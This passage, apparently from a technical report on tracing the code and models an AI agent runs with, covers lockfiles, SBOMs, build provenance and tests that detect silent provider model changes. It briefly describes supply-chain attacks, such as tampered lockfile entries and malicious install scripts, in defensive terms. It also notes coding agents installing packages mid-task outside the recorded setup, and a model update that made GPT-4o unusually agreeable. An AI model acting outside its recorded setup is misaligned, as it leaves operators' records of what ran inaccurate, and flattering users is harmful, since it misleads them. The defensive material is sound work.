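2. It writes the lockfile. For each package, npm records the exact version, the address of the archive and the archive's checksum.
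3. It fetches the archives from the registry or from a local cache.
4. It hashes each archive and compares the result with the checksum in the lockfile.
5. It installs the packages, which means unpacking the archives and sometimes compiling code or running scripts that came with them.
6. The agent starts, and the interpreter loads the files that the program asks for, often only a fraction of what is on the disk.

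The lockfile hash captures the outcome of step 2, even if the operator computes it later. Steps 3 to 6 can all have different results on another machine. *A Review of Attacks Against Language-Based Package Managers* (Bos, 2023) lists writing the lockfile last, after installation, but the lockfile's contents still come from the resolution. On later installs, the package manager can skip step 1 and read the versions from the lockfile.

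Step 4 gives the hash most of its value. If every entry has a checksum, the lockfile hash indirectly covers the contents of every archive, because altering an archive changes its checksum. This holds only if the installation used the lockfile and checked each archive against its checksum.

### Which package managers keep to the lockfile

*The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compares seven package managers, based on their source code, their documentation and tests on sample projects. The table gives the paper's findings on default behaviour, for versions from around the start of 2025.

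| Package manager | Language | Checksums in the lockfile | When the lockfile and the specification disagree | How to enforce the lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | Yes | Silently resolves anew | `npm ci` |
| pnpm | JavaScript | Yes | Silently resolves anew | `--frozen-lockfile` |
| Cargo | Rust | Yes | Silently resolves anew | `--locked` or `--frozen` |
| Pipenv | Python | Yes | Silently resolves anew | `--deploy` or `pipenv sync` |
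| Poetry | Python | Yes | Stops with an error | Default |
| Gradle | Java | No | Stops with an error | Default, once the developer has turned lockfiles on |
| Go | Go | Yes, in a companion file | Has no separate specification; a wrong checksum stops the build | Default |

A Gradle lockfile hash is therefore weaker evidence than the others. It covers the names and versions of the packages but not their contents.

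Gamage and colleagues report that Cargo and Pipenv can ignore an existing lockfile even when nothing conflicts with it, and then update it without a message. For Cargo, this describes `cargo install` better than `cargo build`, which normally uses the locked versions. An operator who passes `--locked` doesn't have to rely on either command's default.

npm's documentation for version 12, the current major release, confirms that `npm ci` still enforces the lockfile. The command stops with an error if the lockfile and `package.json` disagree, deletes any packages already installed in the project and never rewrites the lockfile. Plain `npm install` gives no such guarantee, so an operator should record the installation command beside the hash.

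Most projects have a lockfile to hash. Of 4,859 open-source projects that Gamage and colleagues collected from GitHub, 3,956 (81.4%) stored a lockfile with their source code. The share was 99.7% for Go projects and 0.9% for Gradle projects. The sample favours well-run software, because it includes only projects with at least 42 stars, 10 contributors and 300 recorded changes.

### Equal hashes, different code

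An operator may hash the lockfile in the code repository, but the build machine may not install from that exact file. If the lockfile doesn't match `package.json`, `npm install` resolves the conflicting packages again and writes a new lockfile to the machine's disk. Two machines that do this on different days can install different packages, even though both records contain the hash of the repository's lockfile. Hashing each machine's lockfile after installation reveals the difference.

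Even that hash won't reveal a package that somebody adds later, because running `pip install` inside a live container doesn't change the project's Poetry lockfile. Coding agents sometimes do this too, in the middle of a task, when a test fails because a package is missing. The agent's run record, written at the start, is then out of date.

The installed code can also differ by platform. A single version of a Python package can have several archives, such as one for Linux, one for Windows and one containing source code to compile locally. Poetry and Pipenv can list checksums for all of these in one lockfile, and the installer picks an archive that suits the machine, so two agents can pass every check while running different compiled code. If the installer picks the source archive, the code also depends on the local compiler, which the lockfile doesn't cover. npm lockfiles can include packages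 meant for only one operating system, and npm skips those that don't fit the machine.

Installation scripts can bring in code that no lockfile lists. A checksum covers the script but not a program that the script downloads. Until recently, npm ran such scripts automatically. The security company Socket reports that almost every worm and credential stealer that reached the npm registry since late 2025 ran during installation, before the application had loaded any code. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm 12, released in July 2026, by default runs a dependency's installation scripts only if the project has approved them. pnpm had turned such scripts off in January 2025, according to the blogger Stéphane Robert, who looked up the release dates in the registry.

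npm 12 also refuses by default to fetch packages straight from Git repositories or from arbitrary web addresses. Git packages had been a way around earlier protections. As GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) explains, such a package could include a settings file that replaced the Git program with another one, and so run code even when the user had disabled scripts.

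The same lockfile can produce different files on disk depending on the package manager's version. npm 11 runs packages' install scripts, while npm 12 skips unapproved ones with a warning. A tool that relied on its script to download a component may stop working under npm 12, although neither the package nor the lockfile has changed. The run record should therefore include the package manager and its version.

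Agents also fetch code while they run. A harness can start a tool server with `npx`, an npm command that downloads a package if the machine doesn't have it. That package isn't in the project's lockfile, and neither are skills and plug-ins that the user adds.

Finally, some of the code comes from outside the project, including the language interpreter, the system's encryption library and the web browser that an agent controls. A Python package may call an outside library, so an operating system update can change what the package does. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) covers files in container images that the usual inventory tools overlook, such as software installed by hand.

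### Different hashes, same code

A lockfile hash can also change when the code has not. An npm lockfile contains the project's own version number, so releasing a new version of the agent changes the hash even if every dependency stays the same. It also contains licence and funding details for each package. If a company downloads packages through its own mirror, its lockfile may list different archive addresses. Git can also change the file's line endings when it copies the file to a Windows machine.

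Development packages, which are used to test or build the agent but not to run it, are a common reason the lockfile hash changes when the production agent's code does not. npm can leave these packages out of an installation but still lists them in the lockfile, so updating a test tool changes the hash.

The package manager may also change the lockfile's format. *Maven-Lockfile* (Schmid, Lundell and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds lockfiles to Maven, a Java package manager that has none of its own. Version 3 added new fields to the lockfile, so the same dependencies no longer produced the same file.

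An operator can avoid most false differences of this kind by hashing only the entries that matter. For an npm project, this Python program keeps the location, version and checksum of each package that isn't for development only:

```python
import hashlib, json
lock = json.load(open("package-lock.json"))
rows = sorted(
    f"{path} {p.get('version')} {p.get('integrity')}"
    for path, p in lock["packages"].items()
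    if path and not p.get("dev")
)
print(hashlib.sha256("\n".join(rows).encode()).hexdigest())
```

The condition `if path` drops the project's own entry, whose path is empty. The program ignores archive addresses, because a checksum identifies the contents wherever they came from. Some entries, such as a package in a local folder, have no checksum, so the operator has to hash those files separately. The operator should store this digest beside the hash of the whole file, because a changed archive address can be a sign of tampering.

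Even the checksum of a single archive can change without any change to its code. Schmid and colleagues unpacked a library and repacked it, which altered only the timestamps stored in the archive. Their tool correctly reported a changed checksum, while the project's tests still passed. Schmid and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary builds can miss malicious changes, but the code was the same as before, so there was no malicious change for the tests to detect. The experiment shows that a change in timestamps is enough to change the checksum, so a mismatch does not prove an attack.

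### How a lockfile can preserve or introduce malicious code

A checksum identifies an archive but does not show whether it is safe. The first malicious release of Microsoft's agent-framework was available for 31 minutes. If a developer updated a lockfile during that time, the package manager would have recorded the malicious archive's checksum, and later installations would have accepted the archive because it matched. This could still have happened after PyPI removed the release, because many companies keep copies of packages in a cache or mirror. If the project keeps its old lockfiles, an investigator can use them to find out when the malicious version was added and when it was removed.

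What a checksum proves also depends on where the package manager got it. Bos points out that the package manager usually receives the checksum with the package's other metadata, so an attacker who can intercept the connection can replace both the archive and the checksum. Maven-Lockfile can instead compute a checksum from the copy already on the developer's machine, but Schmid and colleagues note that this can't reveal tampering that happened before the download.

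An attacker can also edit the lockfile itself. Typically, the attacker proposes a small improvement to a project and includes a changed lockfile, in which one entry keeps its package name and version but has a new archive address and a matching checksum. The specification and lockfile still agree, so enforcing that agreement doesn't catch the change, and the downloaded archive matches its checksum. Reviewers often skip lockfiles because routine updates change hundreds of lines. Bos describes a version of this attack on Yarn, another JavaScript package manager. Yarn accepted entries that contained the same field twice and used the second value, so a reviewer who read only the first address would have seen the correct one.

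Tampering changes the lockfile hash, but so does every legitimate update. To tell them apart, the operator has to compare the lockfile's checksums with those the registry publishes for the same versions. npm 12 makes the attack harder because it rejects archives from hosts other than the configured registry by default. The attacker could still try to use a malicious package in that registry.

None of these checks covers the model, the system prompt or a tool on somebody else's server. When xAI's prompt for Grok changed in 2025, an agent that called Grok would have had the same lockfile before and after.

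### Why a library's lockfile does not bind its users

The maintainers of an SDK may test it with a lockfile that specifies `http-client` 2.3.0. When a developer installs the SDK, the package manager normally ignores that lockfile and resolves the SDK's version ranges again, so the developer may get 2.3.1, which the maintainers have never tested. The package manager uses only the lockfile of the project at the top of the dependency graph, because the exact versions in different libraries' lockfiles would often conflict.

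npm long made an exception for a file called `npm-shrinkwrap.json`, which a package could publish to fix its own dependencies. Version 12 appears to end this. npm now advises authors who need to supply a locked set of dependencies to bundle the packages with their own.

Two developers who install the same version of a harness a week apart can get different transitive packages, unless the vendor bundles them. The harness version in a run record doesn't identify all the code installed with it, and the project's lockfile doesn't either if the harness was installed outside the project. The operator needs a separate list of the harness's packages.

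### The case against pinning

Security guides commonly recommend pinning as a defence against malicious releases. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) tested that advice on 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub. For each project, the researchers made a second `package.json` that specified exact versions of its direct dependencies. They used an npm option that ignores releases after a given date to work out what npm would have installed from each file on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023.

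They then counted the floating dependencies, which are the links in the dependency graph that would accept a new release automatically and so could admit a malicious update. Pinning only reduced the median project's count from 65 to 60, because most dependencies are transitive and their version ranges are set in other people's packages. The median GitHub project had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones.

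In large projects, pinning made matters worse. If *F* is the number of floating dependencies and *N* the number of packages in the graph, the fitted model gives the effect of pinning as

change in ln(*F* + 1) = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(*N*)

Pinning reduces the number of floating dependencies by about a sixth in a project with 50 packages, but increases it by about an eighth in a project with 2,000. The effect reverses at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

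The increase comes from the way npm handles conflicts. Suppose an agent accepts any 5.x version of `json-tools` and its SDK needs 5.2.0 or later. npm can install one copy that satisfies both. If the agent pins 5.1.2, npm has to install two copies, and the older one may bring in more packages with their own version ranges. Most other package managers allow only one version of each package, so He and colleagues expect pinning to have little effect there, and no harmful effect.

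Pinning also increased the average number of dependencies with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. These figures are pessimistic for a well-maintained project because they are based on the assumption that nobody updated a pinned package by hand during the year.

He and colleagues studied exact versions in the specification file, not lockfiles. A lockfile also fixes the transitive dependencies, and they recommend that application developers commit one. Only 44.21% of the GitHub projects in their sample did. An agent that an operator deploys is an application in this sense, so the recommendation applies to it.

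Counting floating dependencies also doesn't account for when an operator installs new releases. Recent malicious releases have often disappeared within hours, and an operator who installs nothing new during those hours is safe from them. If a malicious release is available for 31 minutes and falls within the accepted range, a build machine that resolves its ranges afresh every hour has about an even chance of installing it. If the operator enforces a lockfile and updates it once a week at a random time, the chance is 31 in 10,080, or about 1 in 325. Pinning a direct dependency gives the same protection against a malicious release of that package, even if other packages in the graph are not pinned.

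This doesn't work against malicious code that stays available for longer. The bad version of postmark-mcp was available for more than a week, and malicious packages remained available for 209 days on average, according to an older estimate cited by He and colleagues. Weekly updates would have installed malicious code in either case. Waiting before accepting new releases helps against short-lived malicious versions. Since April 2026, pnpm has refused versions less than 24 hours old by default. npm has offered a similar setting since February but leaves it off by default, Robert notes. A 24-hour wait would have kept out the malicious Cline release, which was available for about eight hours, but it also delays urgent security fixes.

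He and colleagues think that coordinated action would achieve more than each project's own precautions. They simulated attacks on the 1,000 most influential npm packages while the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. The average spread of an attack fell by about 30%, or by about 76% if those packages could also impose their locked transitive dependencies on everyone who installed them. These figures are upper limits because the simulation assumed that the maintainers would recognise every malicious update immediately.

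### Inventories of installed and loaded code

An investigator who needs to know what was on a machine can hash the installed files and compare them, ideally with a clean installation from the same lockfile, on the same platform and with the same package manager. Any difference points to a change during or after the original installation, such as a download by a script or an edit to a file. Package managers check archives when they install them but don't normally check the unpacked files afterwards.

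Companies usually exchange this information as software bills of materials (SBOMs). *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) describes six official types, which range from lists of the components the designers planned to use to lists of those the program loaded while running. Many tools just read the specification or the lockfile, and an SBOM made this way can't be better evidence than the file it came from.

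CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner agencies, added several fields that an SBOM should contain, including a hash of each component, the SBOM author's signature and the stage at which the author made the SBOM (before, during or after the build). An SBOM should also include all transitive dependencies and mark missing information as unknown. CISA wants readers to be able to rule out a vulnerability in a program if its SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. An SBOM made before deployment can't support that conclusion for an agent that installs tools while it works.

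As with signed logs, the signature doesn't guarantee that the list was correct when it was signed. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2024) gives the example of an attacker who tampers with the program that generates the SBOM, so that the SBOM lists a different version of a library and hides a known flaw.

An installed package may also never be used. *Classport* (2025), which is about Java programs, criticises lists made from lockfiles because they don't show whether a program loads a dependency in production. Knowing which packages an agent loaded can help rule components in or out as the source of strange behaviour. A package that the agent never loaded could have acted during installation, but its ordinary functions can't have altered the agent's answers.

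Monitoring software can record which files a program opens as it runs. *Bomfather* (2025) describes a system that does this from the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect libraries that the specification doesn't mention. It has to be running before the program starts, because Python keeps loaded modules in memory and may not open their files again.

If nobody set up monitoring in advance, the machine's memory may still show which packages a program loaded. *What You See Is Not What You Execute* (Ali, Case and Ahmed, 2026) describes MEM-SBOM, a tool that analyses a copy of a running Python program's memory. The tool finds the interpreter's internal lists of loaded modules and searches other areas of memory for modules that an attacker has removed from those lists. It then groups the modules into packages, reads their version numbers and writes an SBOM.

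In *Post-Incident Runtime SBOM Generation from Python Memory*, Ali and Case (2026) tested a tool that generates SBOMs from Python memory. They report that, across 51 Python applications, it recovered every loaded package, including those that existing SBOM tools had missed. The tool also examines which functions call which. Ali and Case checked six applications that depended on Tornado, a web library with known flaws, and found that only Streamlit called the vulnerable functions.

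Memory evidence also has limits. Somebody has to copy the memory while the program is running or before the machine shuts down, which is difficult when build machines last only a few minutes. The tool reads version numbers from values in memory that a malicious package can falsify. The copy captures only one moment, so a helper program that has already finished may leave no trace.

### Container digests, reproducible builds and provenance

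A container image digest covers much more than a lockfile hash because it identifies every file in the image, including the interpreter, the system libraries and anything that an installation script downloaded during the build. Two agents whose images have the same digest started with the same files. But some images come in versions for different processors under a common digest, so the record should contain the digest of the version that ran. The digest doesn't cover folders attached from the host or files that the agent downloads after it starts.

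An investigator can conclude less from different image digests than from matching ones. Building the same image twice often gives two different digests, because the build process stores the time or puts files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these variations, so the same source code and tools always produce the same file, and anyone can repeat the build to check. If independent builders all get the same file and the published package differs from it, something was introduced between the source code and the package.

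A lockfile makes this easier but isn't sufficient. Schmid and colleagues used lockfiles to rebuild ten old releases of their own tool and succeeded with nine. They checked whether the old dependencies could be restored and the program built, not whether every byte was the same.

Few operators can rebuild all their packages, so they may have to rely on the builder's account. Build provenance is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. Three projects provide most of the tools for it. in-toto defines a format for signed statements about each step of a build. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of assurance, ranging from provenance that simply exists to provenance from a build service that the project's own developers can't easily manipulate. Sigstore lets a build service sign with a short-lived certificate tied to its identity, and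 records the signature in a public log.

Provenance is a good defence against stolen publishing credentials. An attacker who uploads a package from a private computer can't easily produce a statement from the project's normal build service, so the new release will lack the provenance that earlier ones had. Provenance doesn't help if the attacker changes the source code or the build instructions, because the service will then build the malicious version and sign an accurate statement about it.

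Provenance often names the source code but not everything else the build used. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, runs a project called SBOMit that monitors the build and records the files it reads and the network connections it makes as in-toto statements. These records can show whether an installation script downloaded something during the build, but they don't cover anything that happens afterward. The slowdown was modest in a trial on 98 cloud-software projects, where the median build took 12.4% longer.

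### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Two projects had the same lockfile | Equal lockfile hashes |
| Two projects selected the same production packages | Equal digests of the package names, versions and checksums, without development packages |
| The project selected a particular bad version | The stored lockfile or package list; the hash alone is enough only if it matches a lockfile known to contain that version |
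| The installer used the archives in the lockfile | A lockfile with checksums and a log of a successful installation that enforced it |
| A file was on the machine during the run | An inventory of installed files made at that time, or an image digest and a copy of the image |
| Two agents started with the same files | Equal image digests for the same processor type, and equal hashes of any attached folders |
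| The agent loaded a particular package | A record of loaded files or a copy of the program's memory |
| The agent never loaded that package | A complete record of loaded code for the whole run, including helper programs |
| A release came from particular source code | Valid build provenance from a build service that the investigator trusts |
| The build process added nothing to the source code | A matching result from an independent, reproducible build |
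| A package is harmless | An examination of its code and behaviour; no hash or signature is enough |
| A package caused the abnormal behaviour | A comparison in which only that package changes |
| Two agents used the same model, prompt and remote tools | Separate evidence for each; package records don't cover them |

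## Detecting that a provider's model has changed

Package records cover only the software on the operator's machines. The run record contains little more about the model than its name, which can stay the same while the system behind it changes. In April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became unusually agreeable after a training update, and OpenAI rolled the update back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the label was GPT-4o throughout, so users could not tell which version they were using.

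Providers' own documents seldom show whether a model has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared what nine model providers disclose. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only two published a central list of the snapshots that their aliases pointed to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it served was the one described in its safety documents. Eight kept a changelog, but these recorded launches and prices more reliably than changes to existing models. DeepSeek's release notes show ten releases under the name `deepseek-chat` over 19 months. Some companies that host other developers' models disclose more. Together AI states the numerical precision of each model, and Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents, though a customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

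Backend codes have not been a reliable way to detect model changes. Ristea and Mavroudis tested OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` in spring 2026 by sending the same prompt with the same settings from one account for two months. They collected 11,600 codes for each of six model names. The steadiest name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different codes, and the alias `gpt-4.1` returned 223. An operator who treated every new code as a new model would have had frequent alarms. The codes did show which snapshot an alias pointed to. `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two snapshots tested.

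Some evidence of unannounced changes is also weaker than it looks. One comparison found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, but Chauvin and colleagues note that the comparison was between openly different versions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites the drop as having happened without any version change.

Operators who want to know whether an endpoint has changed have to test it themselves, by sending it fixed prompts at regular intervals and comparing new outputs with old ones. The main difficulty is that outputs vary even when the endpoint has not changed.

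### Why identical requests get different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the inference software uses the temperature, *T*, to turn the scores into probabilities. A token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), so lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. At temperature 0 the software always picks that token, so the same request should produce the same answer every time.

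Even with random sampling turned off, an unchanged model often gives different answers to the same prompt, because computers round numbers. A computer that kept only three significant digits would add 1,230 and 23.4 and get 1,250. Because of this rounding, the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order usually varies because the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, so a customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using it. Many engineers have assumed that the order varies because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but a server that processes exactly the same batch of requests twice gets exactly the same results.

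Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After Thinking Machines rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. Operators who run their own models can choose to accept the slowdown, but customers of a hosted model can't.

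Hardware and routing add more variation. A provider may send successive requests to different processors, which round differently, or to machines with different software.

In the Feynman experiment, one unchanged model gave 80 versions of the answer, so comparing whole answers would constantly raise false alarms. Comparing only the first token would raise none, but it would probably miss many real changes. A useful test has to compare the distribution of outputs and be cheap enough to repeat every few hours.

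### Log probability tracking

The probabilities behind a token contain much more information than the token itself. Some providers return them on request, as log probabilities, for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 0.5 becomes −0.69 and 0.05 becomes −3.0. Chauvin and colleagues built a test on these numbers that needs one token of output:

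1. Send the letter "x" as the entire prompt, ask for one token with its log probabilities, and repeat this in each of the two periods to be compared.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log probability in that list, because it can't have been likelier than that.
3. Average each token's log probability over the responses in each period.
4. Compute the distance *S*, which is the average over all *n* tokens of the absolute difference between the two periods' averages: *S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
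5. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large.

The prompt "x" works even though it is unrelated to the change the operator hopes to detect. Fine-tuning or quantising a model usually alters all its weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. Among the 16 prompts the researchers tried, the longest did only about one percentage point better than the shortest.

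Suppose the list has only two tokens, A and B, and the operator has three responses from each period:

| Response | Log probability of A | Log probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Monday, 2 | −0.52 | −1.18 |
| Monday, 3 | −0.48 | −1.22 |
| Tuesday, 1 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Tuesday, 2 | −0.58 | −1.04 |
| Tuesday, 3 | −0.62 | −0.96 |

The averages for A are −0.50 and −0.60, a difference of 0.10. The averages for B are −1.20 and −1.00, a difference of 0.20. So *S* is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.

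If nothing changed overnight, the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" are arbitrary, and any other division of the six responses into two groups of three should give a similar distance. There are 20 such divisions, and only the real one and its mirror image, with the two groups swapped, reach a distance of 0.15. The p-value is the share of divisions with a distance at least as large as the real one's, which here is 2/20, or 0.10. Most researchers would not count that as a detection. The numbers look clearly different, but three responses per period are too few to give a lower p-value. With ten per period there are 184,756 divisions, and an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001. With that many divisions, a computer tries a random selection instead of all of them.

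To measure the sensitivity of detection methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They fine-tuned some for between 1 and 512 steps, deleted a fraction of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They rated each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a method that uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares the text of longer answers.

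The uncertainty ranges of the first two scores overlap, so log probability tracking's average advantage over the algebra questions may be small, but it is far cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling costs $0.14 per endpoint with log probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers. Log probability tracking also reliably detected much smaller changes, down to the loss of about 0.1% of a model's weights, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and half for the longer answers. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model. In one of the test models, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary fine-tuning step.

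### The field study of 189 endpoints

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, hourly tests of 189 endpoints would produce about 45 false alarms a day. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule in their field study. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly responses with the previous 24, and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

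The 37 suspected changes occurred on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers. Nebius, one of the providers that would not share details of earlier suspected changes, said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable because the weights are public. This is partly because hosts of open-weight models supplied about four-fifths of the monitored endpoints. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. They included the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which returned 129 different backend codes in Ristea and Mavroudis's later test. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that most new codes did not mean a noticeable change in output.

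The strict rule also means the field study would have missed many of the changes in the benchmark. A distance of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and the worked example above, at 0.15, is far below that. So 37 is probably an undercount of the changes on those endpoints, even if a few of the 37 are mistaken.

Log probability tracking works only where providers return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the test more expensive by requiring longer outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service.

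### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called black-box border input tracking (B3IT) for endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

A small change in the model can break such a tie. Suppose the leading token's score exceeds the runner-up's by *g*. If only these two tokens matter, the leader appears in a share 1/(1 + e^(−*g*/*T*)) of the responses, where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the two are tied and an update raises *g* from 0 to 0.05. At temperature 1, the leader's share rises from 50% to about 51%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to over 99%, which shows up within a few requests. If *g* had started at 2, the leader would have appeared practically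 every time at temperature 0.01, before and after the update.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens, their formula for the strength of the signal relative to the noise reduces to

SNR² = *p*(1 − *p*) × (*d*/*T*)²

where *p* is the first token's share and *d* is the rate at which the change in the model moves the gap between the scores. When the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4 as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. When they are not tied, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than 1/*T*² grows, and the ratio falls to zero. At very low temperatures, then, border inputs are extremely sensitive and other prompts are nearly useless.

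Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding creates them, and variation from batch size can change which token wins a near-tie from one request to the next. This makes border inputs easy to find. The operator sends very short prompts at temperature 0, three times each, and keeps any prompt whose first output token varies. On most of the services tested, finding each border input took fewer than 1,500 requests. The operator then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check.

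Chauvin and colleagues measured how far the tokens' shares had moved between the two sets of samples, using the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares), and averaged it over the five prompts. The simplest rule, raising an alarm whenever a token appears in only one set, would cause false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three new samples will all be the same token one time in four by chance.

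B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an enlarged, nine-model version of the earlier benchmark, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at the same price. B3IT still scored 0.87 on models fine-tuned for a single step.

The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78%). They had chosen inexpensive endpoints, so the share could differ for the most expensive models. They had already monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days, counting a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this rule, and one of the changes had a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model. This confirms that B3IT can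 detect a real change in a commercial service, though replacing the whole model is an easy case. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin notes that customers could easily have missed the redirect even though Together AI had announced it.

B3IT needs the first token the model writes, and some services don't return it. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before their answer, and the method failed on two such endpoints on Amazon Bedrock because they did not return those steps. Many endpoints also behave differently at temperature 0 than at temperatures just above it, and Chauvin has no explanation for the size of the difference. Providers may handle temperature 0 as a special case, in which case a test at that setting might not follow quite the same path as an agent's ordinary requests.

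### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a more expensive method that works on any endpoint that returns text. The system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The 800 embeddings make up one behavioural fingerprint.

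To compare two fingerprints, the system computes an energy distance for each prompt, which is twice the average distance between responses from different fingerprints, minus the average distances between responses within each of the two. If both sets of responses come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. The system sums these distances over all prompts and gets a p-value from a permutation test, much as in log probability tracking.

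It repeats this every few hours, always against the same baseline fingerprint. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every four hours, would raise a false alarm about every three days, so Leshin and colleagues accumulate evidence across checks using e-values. An e-value measures evidence of a change and averages at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. One standard conversion turns a p-value *p* into 1/(2√*p*), so 0.01 becomes 5 and 0.25 becomes 1. If the comparisons are independent, the operator can multiply their e-values. The chance that the product ever reaches 20 without a real change is then at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. A large change can push the product past 20 in a single check, while evidence of a small change builds up over many checks.

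The paper does not give the conversion or the threshold that Stability Monitor uses, so readers can't work out its false-alarm rate. The comparisons are also not fully independent, because an unusual baseline affects all of them.

Leshin and colleagues tested Stability Monitor on a model running on their own server, taking a fingerprint every hour and changing one thing in each test. It raised an alarm at the next fingerprint when they switched to another model family, a newer version, different inference software or a quantised copy. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints to detect. Each change produced exactly one alarm, after which the system took a new baseline.

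The system also monitored commercial providers of the open-weight model Kimi-K2. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. The model may not have changed. In November, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, had shown no changes, while nearly every fingerprint from the provider DeepInfra had triggered an alarm. DeepInfra probably did not replace the model every few hours. Its requests may have been going to machines with different configurations, in which case there was no single change to assign a date to. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a newer test that reports differences within one test window separately from drift between runs. The two scores can rank the same endpoints differently.

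### Choosing a method

| | Log probability tracking | B3IT | Stability Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Log probabilities | The first token of output, at temperature 0 | Ordinary text |
| Where it works | 23% of responding OpenRouter endpoints | 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints | Any endpoint that returns text |
| Requests per check | 1, pooled over a day in the field study | 15 | 800 |
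| Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 | Not published |
| Small changes detected in tests | One step of fine-tuning | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably | Quantisation at once; a small change in temperature after 18 checks |
| After a change | Continue with the same prompt | Possibly search for new border inputs | Take a new baseline with the same prompts |
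| Likely to miss | Changes that appear only later in an answer; small LoRA updates | The same, and changes behind hidden reasoning | Changes too small to alter the meaning or form of short answers |

Stability Monitor is probably by far the most expensive. If each request used 10 input tokens and 5 output tokens, a fingerprint would cost about 7 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, and taking one every four hours would cost about $160 a year. It makes sense for most operators to use log probability tracking where the provider allows it and B3IT elsewhere. They can save Stability Monitor for endpoints that are very important or that hide the first token.

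Log probability tracking and B3IT cannot detect a change in a provider's default temperature. Log probability tracking reads the probabilities before the sampling temperature affects them, and B3IT sets the temperature to 0 itself. The larger test, Stability Monitor, can detect such a change if its requests leave the temperature unset.

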